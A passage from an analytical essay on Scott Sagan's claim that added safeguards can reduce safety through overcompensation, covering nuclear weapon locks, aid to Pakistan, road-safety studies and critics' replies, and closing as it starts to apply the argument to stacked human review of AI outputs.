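If so, a new nuclear state's best protection was to keep its weapons disassembled, and safety aid might persuade it to stop. Sagan was willing to help with storage-site security, safer weapon designs and staff screening, provided that this didn't make forces readier for use. He thought broader help could be "highly counterproductive" if it convinced these countries that they could safely keep large arsenals on high alert. He wanted the United States and Russia to copy the new nuclear states instead, by keeping very small arsenals with the warheads stored away from the missiles and under civilian control.

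A device can meet Sagan's condition for sharing technology and still cause the problem he warns about, because that problem comes from what people believe the device makes safe. An explosive that doesn't go off in a fire, for example, makes a bomb no quicker to use, so Sagan would presumably share it. But it also gives generals a good reason to think that bombs can sit safely on aircraft all day. A donor who took the warning seriously would have to ask how the recipient planned to operate its weapons, as well as what the equipment did.

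### A lock on the bomb

The best-known technology in this debate is the permissive action link, or PAL, a lock that keeps a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. A PAL protects against unauthorized use by people such as a deranged crew member, an ally acting alone or a thief, whereas most of the devices described so far protect against accidents.

The United States introduced PALs because of the weapons it kept in Europe for its allies to use in a war. American law barred foreign governments from possessing US nuclear weapons, so American custodians held them. With slower weapons, the custodian could withhold the arming plug, without which the weapon could not detonate, but this arrangement was too slow for forces that had to act within minutes. According to an internal Pentagon history published by the Nautilus Institute (2015), NATO's commander in Europe put allied strike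 aircraft on alert in January 1960 with complete American weapons on board and an American guard standing by the plane.

Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the European bases late that year and objected strongly. Chet Holifield, who led the tour, had already said that the United States might have custody of an armed allied plane on the ground, but not "after the wheels are up". His group recommended PALs on every nuclear weapon in NATO Europe.

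In May 1962 President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, described the first locks in a memorandum attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). Bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that opened only when it received a preset number. On some bombs that were hard to modify, a mechanical combination lock would cover the socket for the arming plug. For short-range missiles and artillery shells, custodians would keep the plugs in safes that could destroy their contents.

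Wiesner listed four things a lock might do: stop a psychotic individual, satisfy the law on American control, prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis, and make a stolen weapon useless. He thought the available locks would probably be decisive against a psychotic individual and would deter unauthorised use. They could not fully protect a stolen weapon, because that required a mechanism to destroy the weapon if somebody tried to bypass the lock.

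### The generals object

The Joint Chiefs of Staff resisted, arguing that no single device could be expected to increase both safety and readiness. They also thought the weapons in Europe were safe enough. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Kennedy asked a task force under General Partridge for ways to tighten control. *NATO Nuclear Safeguards*, a memorandum summarising the task force's preliminary answer for Kennedy, reported that the safeguards against accidental detonation were adequate.

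The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy backed Kennedy's decision to develop and install PALs, but worried that the government would put them in every weapons system before anyone had experience of using them. The request before Congress was for $23.3 million. Officials put off a decision about locks for missiles in the United States until they had a feasibility report, according to the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963).

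Wiesner tried to reassure the military that locks need not slow anyone down. Any level of command could hold the number that opened a lock, and in an emergency a senior officer could release it to the American custodian in the field. The weapon would then be as ready to use as it was without a lock. This made PALs easier to accept, but it also let commanders give up the protection in a crisis, when they would need it most.

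Whether a lock makes forces readier depends on what it replaces. NATO's alert aircraft in 1962 already had bombs hanging under them with only a guard beside them, so a lock added a step before the bombs could be used. A new nuclear state that stores its weapons in pieces may have a custodian keep an essential part in a storehouse. A lock would let its forces put that part back in the weapon while leaders kept control by withholding the code. Because a code can be sent by radio much faster than a truck can carry a part, a lock could fail Sagan's condition in such a state.

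### Did PALs help to send more weapons to Europe?

There is some evidence that locks encouraged riskier deployment. In 1961 Kennedy stopped sending additional weapons to Europe for allied forces while his officials reviewed NATO's strategy and the control of the weapons. He lifted the freeze in April 1962, and the same order told the Atomic Energy Commission to urgently develop the locks, known as permissive action links (PALs). *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962), a record of a briefing on 1 May, lists priority for the locks among the conditions he attached. The plan was to send about 1,000 more warheads, bringing the total for allied forces to roughly 1,580 by July.

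The locks also helped to answer critics. When a committee staff member asked whether the government would publish its rules for armed allied aircraft on alert, officials replied that more detail would be undesirable until PALs had made American custody more effective. The committee had demanded locks but did not ask the government to delay the new weapons.

But officials gave a different main reason for sending them. The United States had sold its allies aircraft and missiles designed for nuclear warheads, and Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, said it now had to supply the warheads. He admitted that this was "putting the cart before the horse". McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, feared that the Europeans would otherwise doubt the United States would defend them.

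Gilpatric also told the committee that the warheads would go to Europe before the locks were fitted. Wiesner thought equipping all of NATO's weapons could take until August 1964, and in June 1965 the White House was still ordering installation "at the earliest practicable date". If Kennedy accepted the extra weapons because of PALs, he was relying on locks that had not yet been installed. That would be a particularly bad form of overcompensation, because the weapons would add risk before the locks could reduce it.

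The build-up probably began too early for the locks to explain much of it. Allied squadrons each had two armed aircraft on alert in early 1960 and four by May 1962, before they had any PALs. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy cancelled part of an earlier order and allowed alert aircraft in NATO to carry weapons that the order had apparently barred. Censors have removed the details, but the order was probably his April ban on two-stage weapons, the more powerful hydrogen type. Few if any of those planes' bombs could have had locks by then, so the crisis is a more likely reason for his decision.

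Officials had also forecast in March 1961, a year before Kennedy ordered the locks, that the military's requirements for nuclear weapons would double by 1969. By May 1965 there were more than 5,900 American warheads in Western Europe, and planned deliveries would bring the total to about twice the January 1961 level. The June 1965 order that called for PALs also set the first fixed ceiling on weapons there. If confidence in the locks had been driving the growth, it would probably have continued once they were in place.

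PALs probably made the deployments easier to defend to Congress, and may have made it easier for Kennedy to end the freeze, but they did not create the alert or the commitment to the allies. Similarly, safety devices helped the military win permission for airborne alert, which it already wanted.

### Pakistan

The best-known attempt to help a new nuclear state protect its weapons began after the attacks of September 2001. Lewis (2010), in *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile*, estimates that the United States gave Pakistan about $100 million in equipment and training, around one per cent of total US aid to Pakistan over the period. The equipment included intrusion detectors and systems for tracking nuclear material. Sandia trained about 200 Pakistanis, who then trained others at home, and Pakistan set up a programme to screen staff who handled weapons. Pakistan did not let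 Americans visit its nuclear sites.

The United States withheld PALs from Pakistan. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, which summarised another outlet's report, the Bush administration debated sharing them and decided that the law prevented it. Pakistani officials suspected that American devices might contain a secret "kill switch". Lewis doubts that the law made help impossible, because the Nixon administration had found a way to advise France on warhead safety. French experts described what they were considering, and the Americans told them in general terms whether they were on the right track. Pakistan would have had to reveal a good deal about its designs to get similar help.

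Pakistan made its own coded devices, which its officials called the functional equivalent of PALs. Lewis thinks the devices let a pilot or missile crew arm a weapon by entering a code, but lack the tamper resistance of modern American locks. Pakistan also kept the nuclear cores apart from the rest of the weapons, and the weapons apart from aircraft and missiles.

Sagan had little reason to object to most of this aid, because fences and trained guards protect weapons in storage and so give a country a reason to keep them there. Lewis judged that the weapons were probably safe day to day, and that the bigger danger was an alert in a crisis with India. General Khalid Kidwai, who ran the organisation responsible for the weapons, had said that they would be "ready to go in no time", no matter how far apart their parts were.

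Lewis feared that the aid might cause such an alert. If Pakistani officials thought that working with Americans had revealed where the weapons were, they might bring them out early in a crisis for fear that India would strike them or the United States would seize them. They might also keep a few assembled weapons hidden from the official count. This would make the arsenal more dangerous, but the cause would be fear that the weapons were vulnerable, not overcompensation.

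Forden worried instead that a hidden stockpile would require bases to have procedures for admitting unfamiliar units that claimed to be delivering weapons, and that terrorists could pose as such a unit. They could also pose as an American team if Pakistan had agreed to hand weapons over in an emergency. He doubted that either arrangement existed. Still, he preferred that the United States advise Pakistan and fund physical security without taking a direct part in protecting the weapons.

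Pakistan's nuclear forces did grow while their security improved. The 2010 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* put the arsenal at about 60 warheads, possibly more, and described its aim as a "minimum credible deterrent". The 2016 edition described additional weapons, new types of delivery vehicle and a doctrine of "full spectrum deterrence". It also noted that Pakistan had taken steps to increase confidence in the arsenal's security.

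Sagan's warning would lead us to expect Pakistan's arsenal to grow as its security improved, but rivalry with India is a simpler explanation for the growth. India was expanding its arsenal, and Pakistan was already increasing its production of nuclear material when Lewis wrote. Neither Lewis nor the Congressional Research Service offers evidence that Pakistani planners chose new weapons or a higher alert because they trusted their guards and codes.

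### Should the weapons be safe in a crisis?

The opposing view is that frightened governments will deploy their weapons whether or not the weapons are safe, so it is better if they are safe. Sagan's own examples support this, since the leaders involved do not seem to have needed confidence in a safety device before taking risks. In 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, Marshal Nie Rongzhen of China had a missile with a live nuclear warhead fired 800 kilometres across the country. Sagan writes that Nie apparently understood the risk but thought the weapons programme needed a dramatic success. In the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein gave officers advance authority to launch missiles armed with biological weapons if they believed that Baghdad had suffered a nuclear attack.

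This is a reason to help Pakistan with locks and safer designs. A good lock, unlike a fence, still protects a weapon after a crew has driven it into the countryside. But governments may release the codes in advance because they fear losing contact with their crews. Lewis thought Pakistan might do this, and Wiesner had offered the same option to American commanders.

The opposing view is convincing about crises, but it doesn't account for peacetime. If a lock persuades a government to keep assembled weapons in the field between crises, the country risks accidents and theft every day in return for more safety during a rare emergency. The sensible course would be to offer locks to states that also keep their weapons unassembled, although no donor could easily check that they did. Lewis opposed giving Pakistan detailed PAL designs, mainly because he thought pressing for closer cooperation would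 deepen its suspicions.

The question may soon concern American allies too. Chevreuil (2026) describes a renewed debate in Washington about "friendly proliferation", the idea that the United States could permit or even help certain allies to acquire nuclear weapons. Donald Trump raised the possibility for Japan and South Korea in 2016. Offering American locks would probably make such a policy easier to defend, as it did in 1962. But the Americans kept custody of the weapons in NATO, whereas an ally with its own bomb would control its own codes. Sagan counted North and South Korea among the neighbours that would have almost no time to tell a false alarm from an attack.

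## How much added risk would cancel the added safety?

Even if commanders flew armed bombers more often because they trusted the safety devices, the force may still have been safer than before. It was safer if the devices removed more risk than the extra flights added.

Suppose an air force makes *n* armed flights a year, and each flight has a small probability *p* of ending in an accidental nuclear explosion. The expected number of explosions a year is n × p. New safety devices then divide *p* by *k*, and commanders respond by multiplying the number of flights by *m*. The expected number becomes:

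(m × n) × (p ÷ k) = (m ÷ k) × (n × p)

The risk returns to its old level only when *m* equals *k*. If the devices make each flight ten times safer, the force would have to fly ten times as often to cancel the whole gain.

If a safety measure makes each flight k times safer and the force then flies m times as often, it loses (m − 1) ÷ (k − 1) of the safety benefit. A force that doubles its flights after a tenfold improvement loses one ninth of the benefit, or about 11 per cent.

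A force can raise *m* by making each flight riskier as well as by flying more often. If it flies twice as often and each flight is also twice as likely to crash, perhaps because crews take off in worse weather, *m* is four. The managers who approved the Challenger launch made an already planned flight more dangerous by going ahead in the cold.

### An invented example

These figures are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. A force makes 500 armed flights a year and has one crash per 5,000 flights, or one every ten years. One crash in 100 detonates a weapon. Engineers then fit devices that cut this to one crash in 10,000, and commanders raise the number of flights to 4,000 a year. The last row of the table shows what happens if the devices are much worse than everyone thinks and cut the chance of detonation only fivefold.

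| | Flights a year | Crashes a year | Chance that a crash detonates a weapon | Expected detonations a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the devices | 500 | 0.1 | 1 in 100 | 0.001 |
| Devices, same flights | 500 | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00001 |
| Devices, more flights | 4,000 | 0.8 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00008 |
| Weaker devices, more flights | 4,000 | 0.8 | 1 in 500 | 0.0016 |

If the devices work as well as the engineers say, the extra flights cancel only about 7 per cent of the reduction in detonation risk. The risk is eight times what it would have been without those flights, but still less than a tenth of what it was before the devices were introduced. To cancel the whole reduction, the force would have to make 50,000 flights a year, or about 137 a day.

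The devices do not prevent crashes, however. Crashes rise from 0.1 to 0.8 a year, and any of them could scatter plutonium.

With the weaker devices, the risk of a detonation is 60 per cent higher than before the devices were fitted, and the offset is 175 per cent. Commanders would have great difficulty discovering this from experience. At 4,000 flights a year, there would be about eight crashes in ten years. If one crash in 500 detonated a weapon, the chance of no detonation in all eight would be 98 per cent. If one in 10,000 did, the chance would be 99.9 per cent. Ten years without a detonation would therefore be almost no evidence of which devices they had.

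The break-even rule also assumes that people were already doing the dangerous activity. If the Air Force had never flown fully assembled weapons before 1958, as its officers told Eisenhower, such flights had posed no earlier risk to reduce, so the new ones could only add risk.

### Two conditions for net harm

People sometimes knowingly accept more danger for the benefits it brings. Apart from that, overcompensation leaves people worse off in two cases, when they overestimate their protection and when the safeguard leaves some harms uncovered.

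The first condition comes from a model of driving by the traffic researcher Klebelsberg, described in Vrolix's 2006 review, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*. Klebelsberg distinguished how safe a road is from how safe it feels. A change makes a road safer if it improves actual safety more than the feeling of safety, and more dangerous if it does the reverse. For example, clearing the view at a junction can cause more accidents if drivers respond by speeding through it.

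Suppose commanders think their bombs are 100 times safer and fly 100 times as often, so the danger seems unchanged. If they are right, the risk of a detonation stays the same. If the bombs are only five times safer, a detonation becomes 20 times as likely. A smaller increase in flights can also raise the risk. The commanders in the invented example believed in a hundredfold improvement and raised flights only eightfold, which must have seemed cautious, but with the weaker devices a detonation still became more likely.

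Researchers disagree about whether people keep adding risk until the danger feels the same. The psychologist Gerald Wilde argued that they do, because everyone has a target level of risk and adjusts their behaviour to return to it. If he were right, the offset would be close to 100 per cent for any safeguard that people judged correctly. According to Vrolix, critics object that Wilde never explained how people set the target or how anyone could measure it. The economist Sam Peltzman had a looser theory, in which drivers trade some of their added safety for speed or excitement. It does not predict how much they trade, so a driver might keep most of the gain.

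Peltzman's 1975 study of American car safety rules also illustrates the second condition. He argued that the rules of the 1960s had not reduced the overall death rate on the roads and had shifted some of the burden of accidents from drivers to pedestrians. If drivers go faster because they feel protected, pedestrians face more danger without gaining any protection. For a harm that a safeguard doesn't cover, *k* is one, so any extra exposure adds risk with nothing to offset it. The plutonium contamination at Palomares was such a harm, as was the risk at Thule that a crash would look like a Soviet attack.

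Whether the uncovered harm outweighs the gain depends on how bad each harm is. In the invented example, with the good devices, the changes together remove 0.00092 detonations a year and add 0.7 crashes. If every crash scattered plutonium, a detonation would have to be more than about 760 times as bad as a contaminated crash site for the force to be better off. A hydrogen bomb exploding over a city would easily be that much worse, but one exploding over empty ice might not be.

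For the American bombers, the evidence for the second condition is stronger than for the first, because the flights did scatter plutonium. Officers probably overrated the protection against detonation too, but without knowing by how much, nobody can say whether *m* exceeded *k*.

### When managers keep adjusting

In the invented example, commanders change the number of flights once, but real managers keep reacting to how safe they feel. Ghaffarzadegan included this continuing reaction in his simulation of guards and risky facilities. The equations he published with the 2007 conference version show how much his results depend on the reactions he chose.

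His managers add facilities at 15 per cent a year when they think security is exactly on target, at 40 per cent a year when they think it is at least 10 per cent above target, and not at all when they think it is 15 per cent or more below. If security seems to be half the target, they also run existing sites less intensively, which lowers each site's need for guards by almost 30 per cent.

These rules explain why overcompensation did not by itself make security backfire. New facilities need guards, so expansion opens a gap in security. When the managers notice the gap, they hire guards and slow expansion, and they stop expanding if the gap gets large. In the steady state of his equations, growth is about 12 per cent a year and security stays about 3 per cent below target, until the budget for guards runs short.

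The number of facilities would double in about six years at that rate. His measure of security would barely change, because it corresponds roughly to *p* in the formula, and the doubling changes *n*.

The managers in the model also learn unusually well. Their perception follows real security with a six-month lag, so their errors are temporary, which makes the first condition for net harm hard to meet. Commanders of nuclear forces had no such feedback, because accidental detonations are too rare to show how well the safety devices worked. They were also less willing to cut back. Strategic Air Command continued its airborne alert after Goldsboro, whereas Ghaffarzadegan's managers would have reduced operations once they saw how little protection they had had.

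### Why the system became fragile

Ghaffarzadegan (2008) nevertheless concluded that overcompensation was dangerous. He wrote that it leads to a "critical state" in which a common-mode failure, here an insider among the guards, can easily do damage.

He assumed that managers could properly supervise ten guards and that this number stayed fixed. Each guard's chance of being an insider is 0.05 per cent in a force of ten and 0.1 per cent in a force of eleven, but 1 per cent in a force of twelve. Insiders make the terrorists much stronger, so each site needs more guards. By his equations, if two ordinary sites have eleven guards each, each site needs about eleven, but if they have twelve each, each site needs 22.

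One extra guard can therefore double the number of guards needed. Managers respond to the shortfall by hiring more people, whom they supervise even less well. The sudden jump in need makes the system fragile, and Ghaffarzadegan chose where it occurs. A more gradual increase would have slowed the collapse and might have let the managers catch up.

Overcompensation matters because it brings the system to a dangerous point. If the terrorists are weak, two sites may need only four guards in total, and they are easy to supervise. But the managers feel safe, so they add sites. Once they have six sites, they need twelve guards and have reached the dangerous point. This is why even weak terrorists eventually caused trouble in his longer runs, which included insiders.

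He also tested a remedy: managers expanded their capacity to supervise guards as they hired more of them. Security then held up much better, even with all three of Sagan's mechanisms operating. For a nuclear force, the equivalent would be to add trained guards, inspectors and staff screening before adding weapons or flights. The crews at Malmstrom instead brought missiles into service in 1962 without enough guards.

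### What drivers do

The best measurements of real offsets come from road safety. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, compare seat belt studies and find that crash tests and crash records suggest a 40 to 60 per cent cut in deaths, while studies of whole populations suggest about 10 per cent. Riskier driving can explain only part of this gap, so the offset is smaller than the 80 per cent or so that the figures imply at face value. Careful drivers are more likely to wear belts, which makes belts look better in crash records, and a seat belt law persuades only some drivers to wear one.

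More direct tests suggest a smaller response. If belts made people drive much more dangerously, more pedestrians and cyclists should die after a state introduces a belt law. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found no significant evidence of this. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis with 22 more years of data and estimated that laws allowing police to stop a driver just for not wearing a belt cut deaths among vehicle occupants by 5 to 9 per cent. Deaths among other road users showed little sign of rising, although they rose in a few versions of the analysis.

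Newer devices also seem to keep much of their benefit. *AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2026) used records of all vehicles registered in Texas to study systems that brake automatically or warn drivers who drift out of their lane. The systems cut accidents by 11 to 14 per cent after allowing for any change in how people drove.

These findings suggest that an offset above 100 per cent is unusual for drivers, but they are a weaker guide to bombers. A driver who feels safer can go a little faster or make a few more trips but can't easily drive eight times as far, whereas a government can multiply its armed flights eightfold with a single order.

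## What have critics objected, and what can be answered?

Nobody has data comparable to road researchers' counts of crashes and deaths to show how nuclear organisations respond to new safeguards. Sagan's critics raised this problem, along with doubts about his theory, as soon as his article about guards appeared. Most of them focused on guards, so an objection that weakens his account of shirking may not weaken his overcompensation argument.

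### How strong are the effects?

Bunn accepted that extra guards could make a site less secure, but objected that Sagan had not shown how likely this was. In Sagan's model of shirking, each added guard lowered every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplied every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for each guard added, so that it falls but never reaches zero. He also tried a milder multiplier of 0.95.

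His last curve starts from the opposite assumption. A lone guard at a large site is only 10 per cent effective, and each guard's effectiveness rises by a fifth with every addition until there are ten. After that, shirking gradually makes each guard less effective. The table shows each force's chance of stopping an attack if one successful guard is enough.

| Guards | Subtract 15 points (Sagan) | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 | Improve, then decline |
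|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 15 | 0% | 70% | over 99% | over 99% |

Bunn thought multiplying was more plausible than subtracting because many facilities employ large guard forces, so their managers evidently don't believe that guards become useless after the first handful. This is a good argument against a collapse at six guards, but a weaker one against a gradual decline, which managers might not notice. Part of Sagan's warning also holds with multiplying, since at a multiplier of 0.85 a site with ten guards is still less secure than a site with five.

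Bunn had practical reasons to think that guards might perform better in larger numbers. Guards at some American nuclear plants had told interviewers that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned. A larger force might stand and fight. It would also have enough people to apply the two-person rule to critical tasks, and one traitor among twenty guards would matter less than one among five. But Bunn also cited evidence that some plants had responded to the 2001 attacks by making their guards work longer hours, hiring in a hurry and holding down pay.

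Bunn proposed settling the question with data from mock attacks, which American regulators already required at nuclear sites. In these tests, a team tried to break in, and both sides used a more realistic version of laser-tag weapons. Researchers could compare the results for guard forces of different sizes. Bunn wanted people from outside the guard force to design the tests, because he doubted that guards would seriously consider that they might be shirking. The tests would probably still understate shirking, since guards know when a test is happening.

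Mock attacks would reveal much less about overcompensation, because they test one site at a time. To measure it, researchers would need to compare what organisations did before and after adding guards with what similar organisations did without adding any. Good test results could make the problem worse by giving managers more reason to trust their guards and expand.

Bunn's objection therefore applies fully to overcompensation. Sagan didn't estimate how large the effect is in nuclear organisations, and the records of airborne alert aren't enough to estimate it. They are good evidence that officers used safety devices to argue for more flights, but not of how many flights they would have made without the devices.

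### Are guards backups at all?

Sagan measured a guard force by its chance of stopping an unspecified attack. Bunn pointed out that twenty guards might do little better than ten against three attackers, but much better against a dozen. Regulators therefore specify the number and skill of the attackers each site must be able to defeat.

Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, argued that redundancy in Sagan's sense has little relevance to protecting nuclear sites. As Ghaffarzadegan summarises the objection, a true backup must be able to do the whole job, and one guard may not be able to. If it takes several guards to defeat an attack, they aren't backups for one another.

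Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, reserve "true redundancy" for identical units doing the same task when only the best result counts, as with parallel communication lines, where one message getting through is enough. In "expanded capacity", every unit's work counts, as with the armoured divisions that the United States increased from five to sixteen during the Second World War. If it takes eight guards to defeat the expected attackers, the eighth guard is capacity and the ninth is the first backup.

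This is a serious problem for Sagan's guard model and Bunn's curves, because both assume that one successful guard is enough. It only slightly weakens the overcompensation argument, which applies to any protection that managers trust. And many safeguards on nuclear weapons were true backups anyway.

Apostolakis instead recommended a "risk-informed" approach, which generally means estimating the likelihood and harm of different attacks, then choosing protection to match. This is sensible, but it could miss overcompensation if analysts assume a fixed number of sites while managers plan to open more.

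Carroll suggested looking at both the logic of a design and the logic of its operation. Shuttle designers added the secondary O-ring as a reserve, but by 1985 shuttle operators were treating it as a reason to keep flying with damaged primary rings. This idea supports Sagan and suggests looking for overcompensation where operators treat a reserve as part of the normal margin.

### Did Sagan exaggerate?

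Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, complained that an earlier article in *Risk Analysis* had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. Ghaffarzadegan identifies the article as Sagan's. Yellman distinguished between failures that spread from one part to another and failures in which an outside cause disables several parts, and he illustrated both with the service record of jet engines on large airliners.

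Sagan's own airliner example shows how much the benefit of a backup can depend on an assumed number. He assumed that 40 per cent of engine failures spread, so a second engine cut disasters by only a fifth. If 5 per cent spread, it would cut them by almost nine tenths, from 1,000 to about 109 in every 100,000 flights. A third engine would raise the number to about 150, so Sagan would still be right that two engines are better than three. If only 1 per cent spread, the second engine would cut disasters to about 30, and a third engine would make almost no difference.

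Sagan could fairly reply that he meant his numbers only to show how a backup can do harm, but readers could easily come away thinking that backups usually achieve little. His research on nuclear weapons has a similar bias, because he was looking for accidents and close calls. Backups that work leave less of a record than failures do, although some cases are known, such as the separate radar that helped to end the false alarm of 1979.

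Neither of Yellman's categories covers overcompensation, so even if Sagan exaggerated how often failures spread, he may still have been right about how people respond to safety measures.

### Removing the danger instead

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, agree that redundancy encourages risk-taking, and they partly blame the decision to launch Challenger on overconfidence in the second O-ring. But they consider redundancy one of the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe.

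They would rather remove a hazard, or make it much less likely by other means. For example, engineers can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, or shape electrical connectors so that a technician cannot join the wrong wires. Such a connector might have prevented the miswired alarm at Volk Field.

Backups also don't prevent accidents in which no part fails. When the Mars Polar Lander lowered its legs, they produced a brief false signal, as engineers knew they would. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines, so the lander crashed. The legs and the software had both worked as specified. A second computer running the same software would also have shut down the engines.

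Removing a hazard leaves much less room for overcompensation. Once SAC took the bombs off the plane that watched Thule, it could have flown the plane ten times as often without any risk that a crash would cause a nuclear detonation or plutonium contamination. In the break-even formula, this is an infinite improvement, so no number of flights could cancel it.

But removing the hazard would have defeated the purpose of the other airborne alert flights, which was to have bombs ready to drop. Leveson and colleagues acknowledge that engineers keep complex designs partly because simpler ones may not do the job well enough. Many of the measures they recommend also reduce a hazard without removing it, and people can respond to those as they would to a backup. If an Air Force fitted its bombs with an explosive that rarely went off in a fire, it might decide it could fly them more often.

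Their argument is a good reason for designers to avoid relying on backups when they can, but it doesn't show that Sagan was wrong about what happens when they must.

### The high reliability theorists reply

The 1993 book had already provoked an argument with the Berkeley researchers who studied organisations with good safety records. Bourrier (2011), in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, credits Sagan with launching the public debate between the Berkeley group's theory and Perrow's. Bourrier is sympathetic to the group and has done similar fieldwork at nuclear power plants.

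Todd La Porte, one of the group's founders, replied in 1994 with *A Strawman Speaks Up*. He denied that the two theories were rivals and said that his group's work could be seen as a continuation of Perrow's. Perrow disagreed in a reply in the same journal. He also suspected that the Berkeley researchers had become too close to the organisations they studied to judge them objectively.

La Porte had a point. His group never argued that every organisation running a dangerous technology was highly reliable, and never counted NASA among those that were. Gene Rochlin, another founder, worried that the label "high reliability" sounded like a fixed standard, and thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better. An accident at NASA or a close call at SAC would therefore refute the theory only if the organisation had the qualities the group described.

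This defence makes the theory harder to refute with Sagan's evidence but also less useful. If only organisations with excellent records qualify, the theory cannot be used to predict which organisations will have accidents.

The two sides also used different evidence. The Berkeley group spent days at a time on aircraft carriers, watching and interviewing crews at work, while Sagan and Perrow relied mainly on documents, many written after something had gone wrong. Fieldwork is better for detecting shirking, because an observer can see whether the second person checks. Documents are often better for detecting overcompensation, because a few people far from the flight deck may decide to run a system harder. The best documents on airborne alert were also not written after the event.

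The carriers are a weak test of overcompensation for another reason. According to Leveson and colleagues, the Berkeley group studied them in peacetime, when commanders could postpone flights in bad weather with little consequence. Sailors on a training exercise had less reason to use up their safety margin than a general who expected a surprise attack. We could therefore conclude little about SAC from finding few signs of overcompensation on a peacetime carrier.

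Later writers tried to reconcile the theories. Bourrier lists several who thought them complementary, but says that the dispute over redundancy remains unresolved.

### Does Sagan's evidence undermine his advice?

Sagan wanted governments to manage their nuclear weapons more safely, help other nuclear states do the same, and discourage more countries from building bombs. He thought abolishing the weapons was unrealistic and possibly dangerous, because a state could rebuild them in secret.

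His own evidence supports an argument against this programme. If organisations will always have accidents, then as long as rival states keep nuclear weapons, better management can only postpone a nuclear war. Spending heavily on safer arsenals also shows other countries that the owners mean to keep them. In 2010, for example, President Obama announced an $85 billion upgrade of the American arsenal, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. If countries without the bomb conclude that the treaty is a fraud, more of them may build one. On this view, the only lasting solution would be some kind of world government.

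Part of this resembles overcompensation over a very long period. If safer weapons make leaders more comfortable keeping them, there are more years in which an accident could happen. But the argument about the treaty depends on other countries' resentment and does not require anyone to trust a safety device.

The best reply is that leaving the weapons unsafe would be a poor way to get rid of them. Accidents might turn the public against nuclear weapons, but they might also start a nuclear war. Sagan also didn't recommend safety improvements alone. He favoured small arsenals with warheads stored away from missiles as well. The predicted spread has not happened so far. Nine states had nuclear weapons in January 2026, the same number as in 2010. That period is too short to refute an argument about the distant future, but the record doesn't support neglecting safety now.

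### When is extra risk a reasonable trade?

The charge that the theory can explain anything is harder to answer. If an organisation takes more risks after adding a safeguard, that looks like overcompensation, but if it doesn't, Sagan's defenders can say that its managers didn't trust the safeguard. His general claim, that extra protection *may* reduce safety, is compatible with both outcomes.

The parent theories have the same weakness. Leveson and colleagues observe that readers could take Sagan's near-accidents as proof of either luck or a robust system.

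No single case can refute the general claim that overcompensation may happen. Claims about particular cases are easier to test, provided that historians decide beforehand what would count against them. The claim that a safeguard increased risk looks weak if the increase began before the safeguard arrived, if similar organisations without it increased their activity just as much, or if managers carried on as before after learning that it was unreliable. Some of the nuclear cases fail these tests. NATO put armed allied aircraft on alert before they had PALs, and SAC kept flying after Goldsboro.

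A more basic difficulty is that people often add safety measures so that they can do more. Airports install instruments that let aircraft land in fog, so more landings in fog don't mean the instruments have failed. Dulac and colleagues make a similar point about aircraft carriers, which could reduce accidents by flying only in perfect weather with their most experienced pilots, but would then be useless for training crews to fight. They add that engineers can estimate a risk but cannot settle whether it is worth taking, because that is partly a moral and political question.

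The share of a safety gain lost to extra risk-taking doesn't show whether taking the extra risk was a mistake. A force that doubles its flights after a tenfold improvement in safety keeps most of the gain, but the decision is still a bad one if the flights serve no purpose. A hospital might lose 90 per cent of the gain from a safer operation by offering it to sicker patients, and still be right because those patients would otherwise die.

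A better test is whether the people who approved the extra activity would still have done so if they had known how well the safeguard worked and what it did not cover. If they would have, they made a trade-off, even if others would have chosen differently. Otherwise, they took a risk they had not really accepted, which is the kind of overcompensation Sagan was right to warn about. Under this test, not every increase in activity counts as an error, but historians must judge what people would have done with better information.

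Challenger probably fails this test. Lund would hardly have recommended the launch if he had been convinced that cold could disable both rings. Eisenhower's approval of the armed flights is a mixed case. He seems to have deliberately accepted the risk of scattered plutonium, but he relied on the officers' assurances about nuclear detonation. If they had told him that a crash could undo several safeguards at once, as happened at Goldsboro, he might have refused, or he might have thought the Soviet threat serious enough to go ahead.

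Even a well-informed decision can be unfair to the people who bear the risk. Leveson and colleagues argue that decisions about acceptable risk need agreement among the affected groups, including the less powerful. The villagers of Palomares had no say in approving flights over their homes, nor did Danish voters in approving flights over Greenland. American officials could reasonably have judged that airborne alert made the United States safer, but they had no good reason to assume that the people under the flight path would have agreed.

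## What does the argument predict when human reviewers are stacked over AI outputs?

Organisations that use AI to write code, answer customers or draft reports often have a person check the output before anyone relies on it. Some stack these reviews, putting the same output through two or more human checks in sequence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework from a seminar on human oversight, notes that oversight may often need to be spread over several people, layers or organisations to work well.

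Sagan did not write about AI review in the works discussed here, so the predictions below are fairly direct inferences from his argument. Bunn remarked in 2004 that the problem Sagan raised about guards arises in virtually any system where someone decides how many people to assign to a safety-critical task.

### Who takes the commander's place?

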